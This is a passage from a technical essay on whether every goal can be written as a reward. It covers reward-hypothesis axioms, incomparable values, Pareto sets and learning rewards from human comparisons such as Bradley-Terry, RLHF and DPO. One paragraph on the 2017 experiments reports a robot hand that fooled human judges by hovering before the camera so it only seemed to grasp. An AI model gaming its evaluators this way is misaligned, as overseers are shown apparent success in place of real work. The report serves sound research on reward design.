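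The factor γ(t) can change from step to step. A constant 1 gives a plain total of the rewards, and a constant below 1, such as 0.9, gives the usual discounted total. A value of 0 marks the end of an attempt. Sutton's original wording mentions only a sum, so a strict reader could say that the theorem proves an amended version of the hypothesis.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh emphasize this difference more. They replace the fifth axiom with *memorylessness*, the condition that if A is better than B, then A is still better than B after any step that could lead to both. Each step then has a reward and a positive *reward multiplier*, which scales the value of everything afterwards and may be greater than 1. A plain sum of rewards needs a stronger axiom, additivity, and preferences can satisfy memorylessness without satisfying additivity. Suppose one operation relieves pain at once, worth 1 point,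 but halves the value of the patient's life afterwards. Another does neither. If the years ahead are worth 10 points, the first operation is worth 1 + 5 = 6 and the second 10. If they are worth 1 point, the first is worth 1.5 and the second 1. In a plain sum, no fixed reward for the first operation gives the right total in both cases.

An engineer can often avoid this problem by changing the *state*, the description of the situation that the reward and the policy may depend on. If the state records that the patient had the first operation, the reward function can give half as much for each later year.

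### Orderings that no Markov reward produces

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, started from behaviour instead of outcomes. They imagined a designer who divides all deterministic policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and asked whether some Markov reward makes every acceptable policy equally good and every other policy worse. No such reward exists for some tasks, such as always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

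Their smallest interesting example has two states and two actions, and a teacher could easily meet it. She has a morning class, an afternoon class and two lesson plans, and she wants to try each plan once, in either order. Write M₁ and M₂ for the rewards of using plan 1 or plan 2 in the morning, and N₁ and N₂ for the afternoon. Both acceptable policies must earn the highest possible total, V:

M₁ + N₂ = V and M₂ + N₁ = V

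Adding the two equations and regrouping gives (M₁ + N₁) + (M₂ + N₂) = 2V. Neither bracketed sum can exceed V, so both equal V. Using the same plan twice is therefore just as good as trying both, so no Markov reward can express even this simple preference for exploring.

To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. They drew 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. More sets had a suitable reward when the acceptable policies only had to earn more than all the others and could differ slightly in how much they earned.

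David Abel and Will Dabney also co-wrote *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, which contains a reply. The teacher's wish violates the fifth axiom, because whether plan 2 is the better choice in the afternoon depends on what she did in the morning. If the afternoon's state includes the morning's plan, a reward of 1 for using the other plan is enough to express her wish. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise describes an ordering of four policies that no Markov reward produces but that a reward machine, a reward rule with a small memory of its own, does. Another of Abel and colleagues' examples involves two policies that differ only in a situation that never arises. Since both lead to the same trajectories, Bowling and colleagues deny that preferring one of them is a preference about outcomes.

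These replies are sound, but they make the hypothesis easier to satisfy, because it now requires only that a coherent goal have a Markov reward under some suitable description of the situation. If that description can include the entire past, any goal that meets the first four axioms has such a reward, but someone still has to decide what the agent should remember.

Adding to the state doesn't help with every goal. After an earlier workshop paper called *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate proved in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) that Markov rewards can't express most tasks that involve several objectives, an attitude to risk, or what the agent could do as well as what it does, such as staying able to return to the start.

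Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that gets 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses to take 0 or 1 more. Its designer wants to limit risk, so it is judged by its average total minus *k* times the variance. If it always takes 1, the total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it takes the opposite of what it got first, the total is always 1. The second policy scores higher when *k* is above 2, so the best choice depends on what the agent already has. Recording the first result in the state makes it possible to reward this policy, but it doesn't reproduce the designer's ranking of all lotteries. Variance is not an average of numbers attached to outcomes, so a ranking based on it violates independence.

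Limits cause a similar problem. Suppose a hospital wants as many recoveries as possible, provided that no more than 5 patients in 100 are expected to die. For every 100 patients, treatment X brings 20 recoveries and no deaths, and treatment Y brings 60 recoveries and 10 deaths, so the hospital chooses X. Now suppose there is only enough of either treatment for half the patients, chosen by lot, and the rest neither recover nor die. X now brings 10 recoveries and no deaths, and Y brings 30 recoveries and 5 deaths, which is within the limit, so the hospital switches to Y. A defender of the axioms can fairly object that nothing has changed for the patients who are treated, yet they now get the treatment the hospital had judged too dangerous. The hospital could avoid the switch by giving each death a fixed weight against recoveries instead of setting a limit. But then it needs *p* again, and it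 may have adopted the limit because it could not agree on one.

Researchers also disagree about which kinds of chance the independence axiom should cover. Engineers often encourage exploration with an *entropy bonus*, which is extra reward for choosing actions randomly. An agent with this bonus would rather toss a coin between two equally good actions than just take one of them, which independence appears to forbid. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) keeps the axiom for chance in the environment but drops it for the agent's own coin tosses, which makes the bonus compatible with the other axioms.

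So the theorem shows that every coherent goal has a reward function if "coherent" means satisfying the five axioms. It can't show that a hospital that sets a limit on deaths is confused. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) conclude that anyone who writes down a Markov reward has accepted all five axioms for that goal and should check whether they are appropriate.

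### Knowing that a reward exists and writing it down

The hypothesis is trivially true when the goal is to follow a known policy that fixes a single action in each state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that the designer can then give a reward of +1 whenever the agent takes that action and −1 whenever it doesn't. By this method, the reward function for good teaching gives +1 for doing what a good teacher would do. That could help train a machine to copy an expert, but it can't help a teacher find out what a good teacher would do.

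Abel and colleagues' method for constructing rewards has a milder form of this problem. It requires a complete list of acceptable policies, so the designer must already know what good behaviour is. Given that list and an exact model of a finite environment, the algorithm efficiently finds a reward that fits or reports that none exists. They tried it on a small grid with a goal square and a fire, where the agent sometimes slipped sideways. The list contained two policies that were extremely cautious near the fire. The agent quickly learned one of them with the constructed reward, whereas the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour. A task may also have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

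Bowling and colleagues' algorithm needs only preferences. It takes every possible step, both alone and repeated once, sorts these short trajectories from worst to best, and finds the value of each by comparing it with gambles between the best and the worst. With three outcomes, a person could answer all the questions in an afternoon. But if a teacher can distinguish 1,000 situations in a classroom and has 20 possible actions, there are 20,000 steps and 40,000 short trajectories. Sorting them takes over half a million comparisons, and seven gambles for each adds 280,000 more. The questions would also be very odd. For instance, the teacher would have to decide whether drawing a diagram for a restless class is better than a 37 per cent chance of the best possible moment in a lesson and a 63 per cent chance of the worst. A person could satisfy all five axioms in principle and still not know how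 to answer.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward of 7 gets its meaning only from the preferences it represents. If so, someone who hasn't yet formed those preferences can't get them from the number. An engineer who has preferences can at least test a reward function against them. A reward function and discount factor together imply an ordering of trajectories, and *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well that ordering matches the intended one.

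Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a more orderly way to design a reward than the usual trial and error. The designer lists what the task should achieve and keeps asking why each item matters, so that "avoid traffic", for example, becomes "minimise time". The designer then chooses a measure for each basic objective, such as trip time in seconds. To weight these measures, someone compares pairs of hypothetical trips, and each answer rules out some possible weights. This takes far fewer judgements than valuing every step, because each measure needs only one weight.

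It works if the measured quantities capture what matters and a weighted sum is the right way to combine them. The first condition is easy to meet for trip time. For passenger discomfort, Shi and Knox give a passenger satisfaction score as an example of a measurable stand-in, but they don't explain where that score comes from.

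## The view that some goals have no single scale

Shi and Knox's method needs someone who can say how much of one good is worth giving up for more of another. An official dividing a district's budget between evening classes and a clinic may not be able to say. Some philosophers think that certain pairs of options have no exchange rate, even for a clear-headed official who knows exactly what the money would buy. A defender of the reward hypothesis would assume instead that the official hasn't worked out the rate yet.

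Goods with no common unit can still be compared, so the lack of a unit is a bad argument for this view, though a common one. Reading and health share no unit, but teaching two hundred people to read is clearly better than treating one sore thumb. *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) gives the example of a lifetime achievement, which adds more to a person's life than a slice of apple pie although no unit measures both. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) likewise treats incomparability as a relation between options, not between aims. The case for the view therefore depends on particular pairs of options that stay unranked after careful comparison.

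### The small-improvement test

Suppose the official compares a class that would teach 60 people to read with a clinic that would treat 70 patients, and judges that neither is better. To test whether they are equally good, the official imagines a slightly better class that would teach 62. If the first two options were equal, the improved class would have to be better than the clinic, just as an extra gram tips a balanced pair of scales. If the official still judges that neither is better, the original options were incomparable rather than equal.

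No utility function *u* can reproduce these judgements. Of two different numbers one is always larger, so "neither is better" requires

u(class for 60) = u(clinic)

The official also thinks that teaching 62 people is better than teaching 60, so

u(class for 62) > u(class for 60) = u(clinic)

and the better class beats the clinic, which the official denies. The axiom that fails is completeness.

Chang's own example is a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie. Someone tastes both and finds neither tastier. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but the eater still finds neither tastier. Chang picks taste because the eater is the authority on it, so missing facts can't easily explain the result. A more serious case is a patient who must choose between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headache. For the test to work, the improvement must be large enough to notice but not so large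 that it decides the choice. A class for 600 people would presumably beat the clinic, so the official has a rough exchange rate, but not a precise one.

Not everyone accepts this conclusion. Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, describe two rival explanations. One is that the options have a ranking that we can't see. The other is that "better" is vague. Like "bald", it may have borderline cases, so that it is neither true nor false that the class is better than the clinic. For someone writing a reward function, vagueness poses much the same problem as incomparability, because in either case no single exchange rate is correct.

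Chang accepts the test but reserves the word "incomparable" for options that can't be compared at all. She thinks the sorbet and the pie are *on a par*, which means that they differ in value, unlike equally good options, but the difference favours neither. In *The Possibility of Parity*, she points out that both sides of the older debate assumed that two things could compare only as better, worse or equally good. She thinks it is reasonable to toss a coin between equally good options but not between careers that are on a par, so the distinction affects what a person should do. A reward function can't represent either parity or incomparability in her narrow sense, so "incomparable" in the broad sense can cover both here.

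### What a single reward rules out

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues argue that a reward function can only encode goals for which every two options can be compared. One of their examples of incomparable options is a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. They also quote Chang's remark that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball except in some respect, such as mass or length. An engineer can always pick one respect, such as the number of people helped per pound, and use it to rank all of the official's options, but the official wanted to know which option was better overall. Abel and colleagues want designers to consider other ways of describing goals alongside rewards.

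Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, use biology to argue against completeness. Evolution keeps producing organisms that survive in different ways, and the success of grass doesn't prevent grasshoppers from succeeding too. Hamidi and Deacon argue that there is no fact about which is better, so no single reward can represent the process that produced them. This is true of evolution, but it is weak evidence about human aims. Nobody was choosing between grass and grasshoppers, so the lack of a ranking there doesn't show that an official who is choosing must lack one.

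Their argument about an animal's drives is stronger. They concede that having many drives does not rule out a single reward, because a fixed formula could merge hunger, thirst and temperature into one number. But many drives work as limits. Suppose foraging today carries a 2-in-1,000 risk of death, resting carries none, and the animal can tolerate a risk of 1 in 1,000. Its best plan is to forage with probability one half. Under a single reward, the expected value of that plan lies halfway between those of foraging and resting, so it can never be better than both. But as with the hospital's limit on deaths, the axiom that fails is independence. An animal with a strict limit on risk might still be able to rank every pair of plans.

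### How forced choices hide incomparability

Researchers collecting judgements to train a machine usually ask which of two options is better and expect an answer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models what happens if the options are incomparable. The judge in the model has two separate scores in mind. When forced to choose, she combines them with a weight *w* on the first and 1 − *w* on the second, but she can't keep *w* from varying slightly between questions.

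Suppose her weight on reading, *w*, averages 0.5 and has a standard deviation of 0.1. Plan X is 3 points better than plan Y for reading and 2 points worse for health. She picks X when 3*w* − 2(1 − *w*) is above zero, which means *w* is above 0.4, and this happens about 84 per cent of the time. In a second pair, X is better by 0.6 points for reading and 0.4 for health. Its average advantage is again 0.5 points, but she picks X every time, because no weight favours Y. An observer who assumes a single scale will conclude that she is careless about the first pair, when in fact she was made to choose before she had settled how to weigh reading against health.

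The general formula in Benavoli and colleagues' proof has the same form. The chance of picking X is approximately

Φ( [t·d₁ + (1 − t)·d₂] / (τ·|d₁ − d₂|) )

where d₁ and d₂ are X's advantages on the two scores, *t* is the average weight, τ is the standard deviation of the weight and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The apparent noise, in the denominator, grows as the two scores disagree. In their model of a robot assistant, the mistake has a cost. A robot that is certain of its estimate of what she wants, and regards her choices as noisy, never gains by leaving a decision to her.

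They conclude that the usual way of collecting preferences for AI systems is "flawed from the start". The proof shows only that a rational judge could look erratic for this reason. It doesn't establish how much of the inconsistency in real data comes from conflicts rather than from haste or boredom. Forced choices can also hide a conflict completely. A judge who always resolves such conflicts in favour of reading will look perfectly consistent, and the machine will learn an exchange rate that she doesn't endorse.

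The obvious remedy is to allow more answers. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let the judge say that the first trajectory is better, that the second is better, that they are equally good or that they are incomparable. In their model each answer has a score, and its probability is proportional to *e* raised to that score. With two objectives, and d₁ and d₂ again standing for the first trajectory's advantages, the scores are

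first better: (d₁ + d₂)/2

second better: −(d₁ + d₂)/2

equally good: α

incomparable: γ·|d₁ − d₂|/√2 + β

The constants α and β describe how readily the judge gives the last two answers, and γ describes how sensitive she is to conflict. With α and γ at 1 and β at 0, she answers "incomparable" 87 per cent of the time when the advantages are 3 and −2. If the −2 becomes +2, she gives that answer 12 per cent of the time and "first better" 72 per cent. The machine can therefore learn from the extra answer where the aims conflict, but researchers have often thrown such comparisons away.

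However, Drago and colleagues prove that no model with the properties they want gives a convex fitting problem, so the usual methods may stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall. Someone also has to tell the learner how many objectives there are. With two, perfect data would identify them, except for which is which and the scale of the conflict between them. With three or more, infinitely many different sets of objectives explain the same answers.

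The sum of the objectives can always be recovered, and in this model it determines which trajectory the judge is more likely to call better, so the model still has a kind of overall score. Although this is an assumption of the model rather than a finding about judges, it makes the model a weaker challenge to the reward hypothesis than it first appears.

### Acting on several scores

A learner that keeps its aims apart uses a *vector reward*, which is a list with one number for each aim, and adds up each number separately. Suppose the official has tried five ways of spending the budget, with these invented results per year:

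| Plan | People who learn to read | Patients treated |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all classes | 60 | 20 |
| Two-thirds classes | 50 | 30 |
| Even split | 40 | 50 |
| Even split, in rented rooms | 35 | 45 |
| Nearly all clinic | 10 | 70 |

The official can reject the rented rooms without an exchange rate, because the ordinary even split teaches more people and treats more patients. One option *dominates* another if it is at least as good for every aim and better for at least one. The options that no other option dominates form the *Pareto set*, which here contains the other four plans.

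The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter test for people with unresolved value conflicts. As London and Mohseni (2025) describe it in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, the person lists the relevant values, considers every weighted average of them, and treats an act as admissible if it scores best under at least one of those averages. If each reader has a weight of *w* and each patient a weight of 1 − *w*, nearly all classes is best when *w* is above 0.6, the even split between 0.4 and 0.6, and nearly all clinic below 0.4. Two-thirds classes is never best, so it fails Levi's test even though nothing in the table dominates it. If several acts pass, the person turns to secondary values, such as which plan is easier to reverse. Levi thought such conflicts could arise because there was no time to reconcile the values or because no unique trade-off existed. London and Mohseni add a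 third reason, that some moral theories forbid the trade-off, for instance by denying that a person can have a price.

The learner can therefore give people a set of acceptable policies instead of a single best one. Wang describes researchers who did this for allocating donated livers in the United States. They simulated hundreds of rules on historical data and recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, and how far organs travelled. They then let policymakers choose among the undominated rules. Designers of driverless cars, by contrast, usually combine safety, comfort and progress into one number, using weights that engineers tune on test scenarios. Wang notes that nobody claims these weights are a defensible ethical judgement.

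A Pareto set doesn't show which choices are hard. Wang points out that preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both be in one, since each does better for some aim. It also doesn't distinguish incomparable options from equally good ones. Telling those apart requires giving a person the small-improvement test.

Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026) reports Chang's view that systems should recognise hard choices and hand them to people, who can then commit themselves to one option. In her view, forcing a ranking distorts the values involved. Handing over the choice suits a budget that someone sets once a year, but not a car that has to choose a path many times a minute. Wang argues that keeping a human in the loop won't be enough in many settings.

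An agent that may choose any acceptable option also needs to remember which options it has turned down. Suppose the official moves from nearly all clinic to nearly all classes, and a year later to a worse clinic plan that teaches 8 people and treats 65. Neither new plan is worse than the one it replaces, yet the last is worse than the first on both aims. Andersson and Hsieh report John Broome's answer that choosing one career over another also means choosing it over any inferior version of the other. The official should likewise rule out any plan that is worse than one already turned down.

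### Exploration methods with no ranking

Incomparability can prevent average reward from ranking the hospital's two exploration methods. Cautious method A was better than bold method B when *p*, the value of leaving a patient unchanged, was above 0.625. If the hospital's considered judgements only narrow *p* to somewhere between 0.7 and 0.9, A is still better. If they narrow it to between 0.55 and 0.75, the methods cannot be ranked.

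A researcher who needs one number might take the middle of that range, 0.65. Method A then averages 0.72 and method B 0.71, and with enough patients this small gap would become statistically significant. But B is ahead by 0.03 at one end of the range and A by 0.05 at the other, and the hospital has no reason to prefer the middle. It would learn more from seeing both averages across the whole range.

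Reporting a separate average for each aim can hide whether a method's runs end in dominated plans. If an exploration method settles on nearly all classes in half its runs and nearly all clinic in the other half, it averages 35 readers and 45 patients. A method that always settles on the rented rooms has the same averages, though all its runs end in a dominated plan and none of the first method's do. Separate averages also require a scale for each aim. Readers and patients can be counted, but curiosity and carefulness can't, so a teacher who wants pupils to have both would need to find two scales instead of one.

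### Whether the trade-off exists after all

The official has to spend the money, and economists would say that the spending reveals the trade-off. Someone who picks the even split acts as if *w* were between 0.4 and 0.6. But no fixed value of *w* would make spending two-thirds on classes the best choice, so even a choice that looks sensible may not reveal a weight. A forced choice may not reflect a preference either. The economists' argument does work against engineers who hope to avoid the question. A driverless car distributes risk between its passengers and cyclists whether or not anyone has defended the distribution, so its designers should at least find out what it is.

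Another possibility, which is harder to dismiss, is that the weights exist and the official is merely unsure of them. An unsure official might also decline to call the slightly better class better than the clinic, so the small-improvement test works only for someone who is confident that neither option is better. Chang's dessert example meets that condition, but a hospital that has barely discussed the value of *p* does not. The official can recover a single scale by averaging over the possible weights, but that average estimates something only if the weights exist. A practical sign of the difference between uncertain and nonexistent weights is whether well-informed answers settle down as people think longer and answer more questions.

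Some conflicts disappear when people describe their options more carefully. London and Mohseni imagine an arborist and a baker who both want the same rare orange. Dividing it looks like a loss for both until they find that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. Similarly, the official might hold the evening classes in the clinic's waiting room and spend the saved rent on both. London and Mohseni prove that splitting an option into finer versions has a positive probability of revealing one that does at least as well as every alternative on each value. They assume that the person's beliefs already allow for such outcomes, which comes close to assuming the conclusion, and they say that success isn't guaranteed. Still, the official should look for such options first because that is easier than agreeing on a weight, although once the waiting room is full, teaching another person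 to read will again mean treating fewer patients.

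## The view that the numbers can be learned from comparisons

An official who can't say how many patients one new reader is worth may still be able to judge from the results of two budgets which did more good. On the third view, a machine can collect many such judgements and work out scores that explain them, so nobody has to write a reward function or choose weights. Supporters of this view assume, as Sutton does, that there is a number to find. Bowling and colleagues also built rewards from comparisons, but theirs were between gambles. Here people compare things the agent has done, so the sizes of the differences between scores have to come from somewhere else.

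### Fitting scores to choices

Suppose a school wants to train a machine tutor. An experienced teacher watches pairs of short clips from the tutor's lessons and picks the better clip in each pair. A second program, the reward model, learns to score clips so that the scores predict the teacher's choices. The tutor then trains by ordinary reinforcement learning with those scores as its reward. As its teaching changes, the teacher compares new clips and the cycle repeats.

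To fit the scores, the engineer needs an assumption about how they affect the teacher's choices. The usual one is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) is the total score of the steps in clip A, the Bradley-Terry model gives

P(A preferred to B) = e^{r(A)} / (e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}) = 1 / (1 + e^{−(r(A) − r(B))})

A *link function* is a rule that turns a difference in reward into a probability of choice. The one used here is the logistic curve. Two clips with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and the higher-scoring clip's chance approaches 100 per cent as the difference grows.

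Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each choice raises the chosen clip's score relative to the other's, in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the opposite answer. If the model gave A a 95 per cent chance, the adjustment is 0.05 when the teacher picks A, and 0.95 in the other direction when the teacher picks B. The scores settle when these adjustments balance, so two clips that split the teacher's choices 73 to 27 end up ln(73/27), or about 1, apart. In practice a neural network computes the score of each step from what the agent observed and did, so it can also score clips that nobody has compared.

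Comparing clips of equal length can't show whether every step should score two points more, because both clips' totals would rise by the same amount. In the maze, two extra points per step determined whether the agent ever left, so the engineer still has to decide whether to add them.

### The experiments of 2017

Researchers had learned rewards from comparisons before, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, were the first to do it with little enough human effort to be practical for modern neural networks. They used simulated robots and Atari video games, and had people compare pairs of clips one to two seconds long. Most of the judges were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took three to five seconds over each pair. Judges could pick a clip, call the two equally good, or say that they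 couldn't compare them. The researchers discarded the "can't compare" answers, which Drago and colleagues want a learner to use.

The researchers also assumed that a judge answers at random one time in ten. The model therefore never gives any choice more than a 95 per cent chance, which limits how much a careless answer can distort the scores. They trained several reward models on different samples of the answers and averaged their scores. They then asked people to compare the pairs on which the models disagreed most, although in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

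Most of the tasks had a true reward that the agent never saw, so the researchers could measure how well it did. On eight robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match an agent trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, 5,500 comparisons gave mixed results. In the racing game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained in the same way on the game's score, because people gave it credit for any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips are hard to judge. In Breakout and Space Invaders it improved, but even with simulated judges who knew the true score it never caught up with ordinary reinforcement learning. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* was harsher, reporting that in Qbert and Breakout the system "failed to work at all". Each result with human judges comes from a single run, so small differences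 mean little.

The backflip is a better test for tasks without a score, because it had no reward function to recover. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, a simulated robot could flip, land upright and repeat. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a reward function the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant flip. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, and the evidence of success is a video.

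Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found that people compared clips more consistently than they scored them. But training on comparisons can still go wrong. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. In the tennis-like game Pong, when people judged clips only from the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies. DeepMind explains that without new feedback, a reward model can only estimate the value of unfamiliar situations, and its estimates may be too high.

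### The method today

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is now a standard part of training language models. A judge usually compares two answers to the same request and picks the better one. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the usual reward model is still Bradley-Terry. Engineers take a language model and attach a small final layer that outputs a single score for the whole answer.

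A popular variant, direct preference optimisation or DPO, needs no separate reward model. It treats the language model's own probabilities as a reward. Up to a constant for each request, the implied reward of an answer *y* is

β·ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives that answer, π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a constant. DPO adjusts the model until these implied rewards explain the judges' choices. As *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, it still assumes the logistic link, so it doesn't avoid the question of where the sizes of the differences come from. (Nor does a reward model always help in practice, as one team found in the Minecraft competition.)

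### Where the sizes of the differences come from

Suppose three possible outcomes of a lesson are worth 0, 1 and 3, and the judge's choices follow the logistic curve.

| Outcomes compared | Difference in value | How often the judge prefers the better one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 88% |
| 0 and 3 | 3 | 95% |

Anyone who knows the curve can calculate the difference in value between two outcomes as ln(p/(1 − p)), where *p* is the frequency in the last column. This gives back 1, 2 and 3. The sizes of the differences can be recovered without asking the judge about them, because the judge makes more mistakes when two outcomes are close in value.

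A judge who never makes a mistake picks the better outcome 100 per cent of the time in all three rows. Those answers fit the values 0, 1 and 3, but they also fit 0, 2 and 3. Suppose the teacher must choose between a lesson plan that always produces the middle outcome and one that is equally likely to produce the best or the worst. The second plan has an average value of 1.5, so it is better if the middle outcome is worth 1 and worse if it is worth 2. The teacher therefore cannot choose between the plans from a perfect judge's answers alone. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that when the link function is a step, which jumps straight from 0 to 1, even unlimited comparisons may not determine the best policy. Their example is the same as this one apart from its unit and zero.

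They also show that a judge's mistakes are not enough if nobody knows the link function. In their example the judge prefers the best outcome to the middle one 70 per cent of the time, the middle to the worst 80 per cent, and the best to the worst 90.3 per cent. The logistic curve explains this with values of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A different curve, made of straight lines, explains it equally well with values of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. On the first set of values, the middle outcome is worth a 62 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 38 per cent chance of the worst. On the second it is worth a 60 per cent chance of the best. A plan with a 61 per cent chance of the best outcome is therefore worse than the middle outcome on one account and better on the other. (The printed proof has the 61 and 39 per cent the wrong way round, which would make the middle outcome better on both.)

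The two curves nearly agree here, but they need not. For the judge with frequencies of 73, 88 and 95 per cent, suppose we know only that a larger difference produces a clearer preference. Then the step from middle to best must be larger than the step from worst to middle, because the judge gets it right more often. The middle outcome is therefore less than halfway up, and an even gamble between the extremes is better, whatever the curve. But we can't tell how far below halfway it is. It could be worth a 45 per cent chance of the best outcome or a 5 per cent chance, and the figure of 33 per cent comes only from choosing the logistic curve.

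### When mistakes do not measure importance

The method works less well when people make hardly any mistakes. Nearly everyone would rather see a patient recover than stay the same, and for most illnesses nearly everyone would rather see the patient stay the same than die. The hospital's choice between its cautious and bold methods depends on *p*, the value of leaving a patient unchanged, but it could collect a million such comparisons and learn almost nothing about *p*.

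Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make the same objection to the training of language models. Judges will almost always prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Bradley-Terry gives both improvements the same size because both produce a frequency near 100 per cent. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that uses only data on which answer is better can always pick the model its developer would prefer, since those data don't show which improvements matter most. They add that real data sets usually contain only one comparison of any two answers, so the frequency can't be read from the data. A reward model can pool similar pairs, but pooling won't separate the medical error from the spelling mistake if judges are nearly unanimous about both.

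Their remedy is to ask people how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. They collected over 25,000 such judgements, which took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than plain comparisons. They then trained one model on the amounts and another on the choices alone, and tested how well each predicted amounts it hadn't seen. The model trained on the amounts had a mean squared error 56 per cent lower, which shows that the amounts contain information that Bradley-Terry doesn't recover from the choices. The test can't establish whether the amounts are right, because it used more amounts of the same kind, and nobody actually paid anything. The method also assumes that five dollars is worth five times as much as one dollar to the person answering.

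Conflicting values can also make a judge inconsistent, as in Benavoli and colleagues' model. A logistic reward model would wrongly represent this conflict as a small difference in reward between the options.

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, do not need to know the link function. Their algorithm makes a small random change to the policy, runs the old and new versions several times each, and asks the judge which batch of trajectories is better on average. It repeats this for many pairs of batches, and the majority vote determines whether the policy moves a little in the direction of the change or away from it. Because the algorithm uses only the direction of the difference, any link function will work if it is smooth and larger differences produce clearer preferences. However, the judge now has to weigh a batch with one disaster and nine good lessons against a batch of ten mediocre ones.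 Zhang and Ying concede that people may not be able to do this for large batches, while small batches make it harder to tell similar policies apart. They also prove only that the policy reaches a point where small changes no longer help, which may not be the best policy overall.

### An ordinary learner with a human judge

If the link function is known, learning from comparisons is not much harder than learning from rewards. Wang and colleagues show this with a program they call a *preference-to-reward interface*, which connects a human judge to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that requires numerical rewards.

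The interface first runs a random policy once and keeps the result as a reference trajectory. It also keeps a list of the reward functions consistent with the judge's answers so far. When the algorithm requests the reward of a new trajectory, the interface uses each function on the list to compute the difference in reward between that trajectory and the reference. If the functions give nearly the same difference, it returns that difference without consulting the judge. Otherwise, the judge compares the two trajectories many times. The interface converts the new trajectory's share of wins into a difference in reward (88 wins in 100 become a difference of 2), returns it, and removes the reward functions that fit it badly.

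Wang and colleagues prove that any algorithm that can tolerate small errors in its rewards will, with high probability, find a nearly optimal policy this way. It needs no more attempts at the task than it would with the true reward. The number of comparisons is at most roughly

d² / (α²·g²)

where *d* measures how complicated the possible reward functions are, *g* is the error that the algorithm can tolerate, and α is the smallest slope of the link function. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, so an agent can practise for a very long time without wearing out the judge.

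The guarantee assumes that the true reward function is on the list from the start, that the link function is known, and that its slope is never below α. The last assumption can be expensive. The logistic curve has a slope of 0.25 in the middle, but where the rewards differ by 10 its slope is about 0.000045. A judge would then pick the worse trajectory only once in about 22,000 comparisons, and it takes a huge number of comparisons to measure so rare a mistake. With up to one point of reward per step, the bound can grow exponentially with the length of an attempt. Wang and colleagues suspect that a better analysis could remove this problem. The interface also needs the judge's repeated answers to be independent, whereas a teacher who sees the same two lessons a hundred times will probably give the same answer a hundred times. (If preferences run in a circle, no reward function fits them at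 all, and Wang and colleagues replace the best policy with a different target, the von Neumann winner.)

This makes exploration easier, as long as the assumptions hold. The algorithm behind the interface does all the exploring, so researchers can use existing methods based on uncertainty bonuses unchanged. They could even compare these methods by average reward again, in units learned from the judge. Learning the whole reward function first would require finding informative trajectories to show the judge, which Wang and colleagues note can be at least as hard an exploration problem as the original task.

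### Deciding what to show the judge

Comparisons add a second exploration problem, because the agent must choose what to ask as well as what to do. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, handle both with random noise. Before each attempt, their algorithm adds noise to its estimate of the reward, with more noise where it has less evidence, and follows the policy that looks best under the noisy estimate. It then takes one trajectory from the latest policy and one from the previous policy, and asks for a comparison only if many noisy versions of the reward differ enough in how they compare the two. Christiano and colleagues took both clips from the same policy, and Wu and Sun point out that such clips become more alike as the policy settles, so comparing them reveals less.

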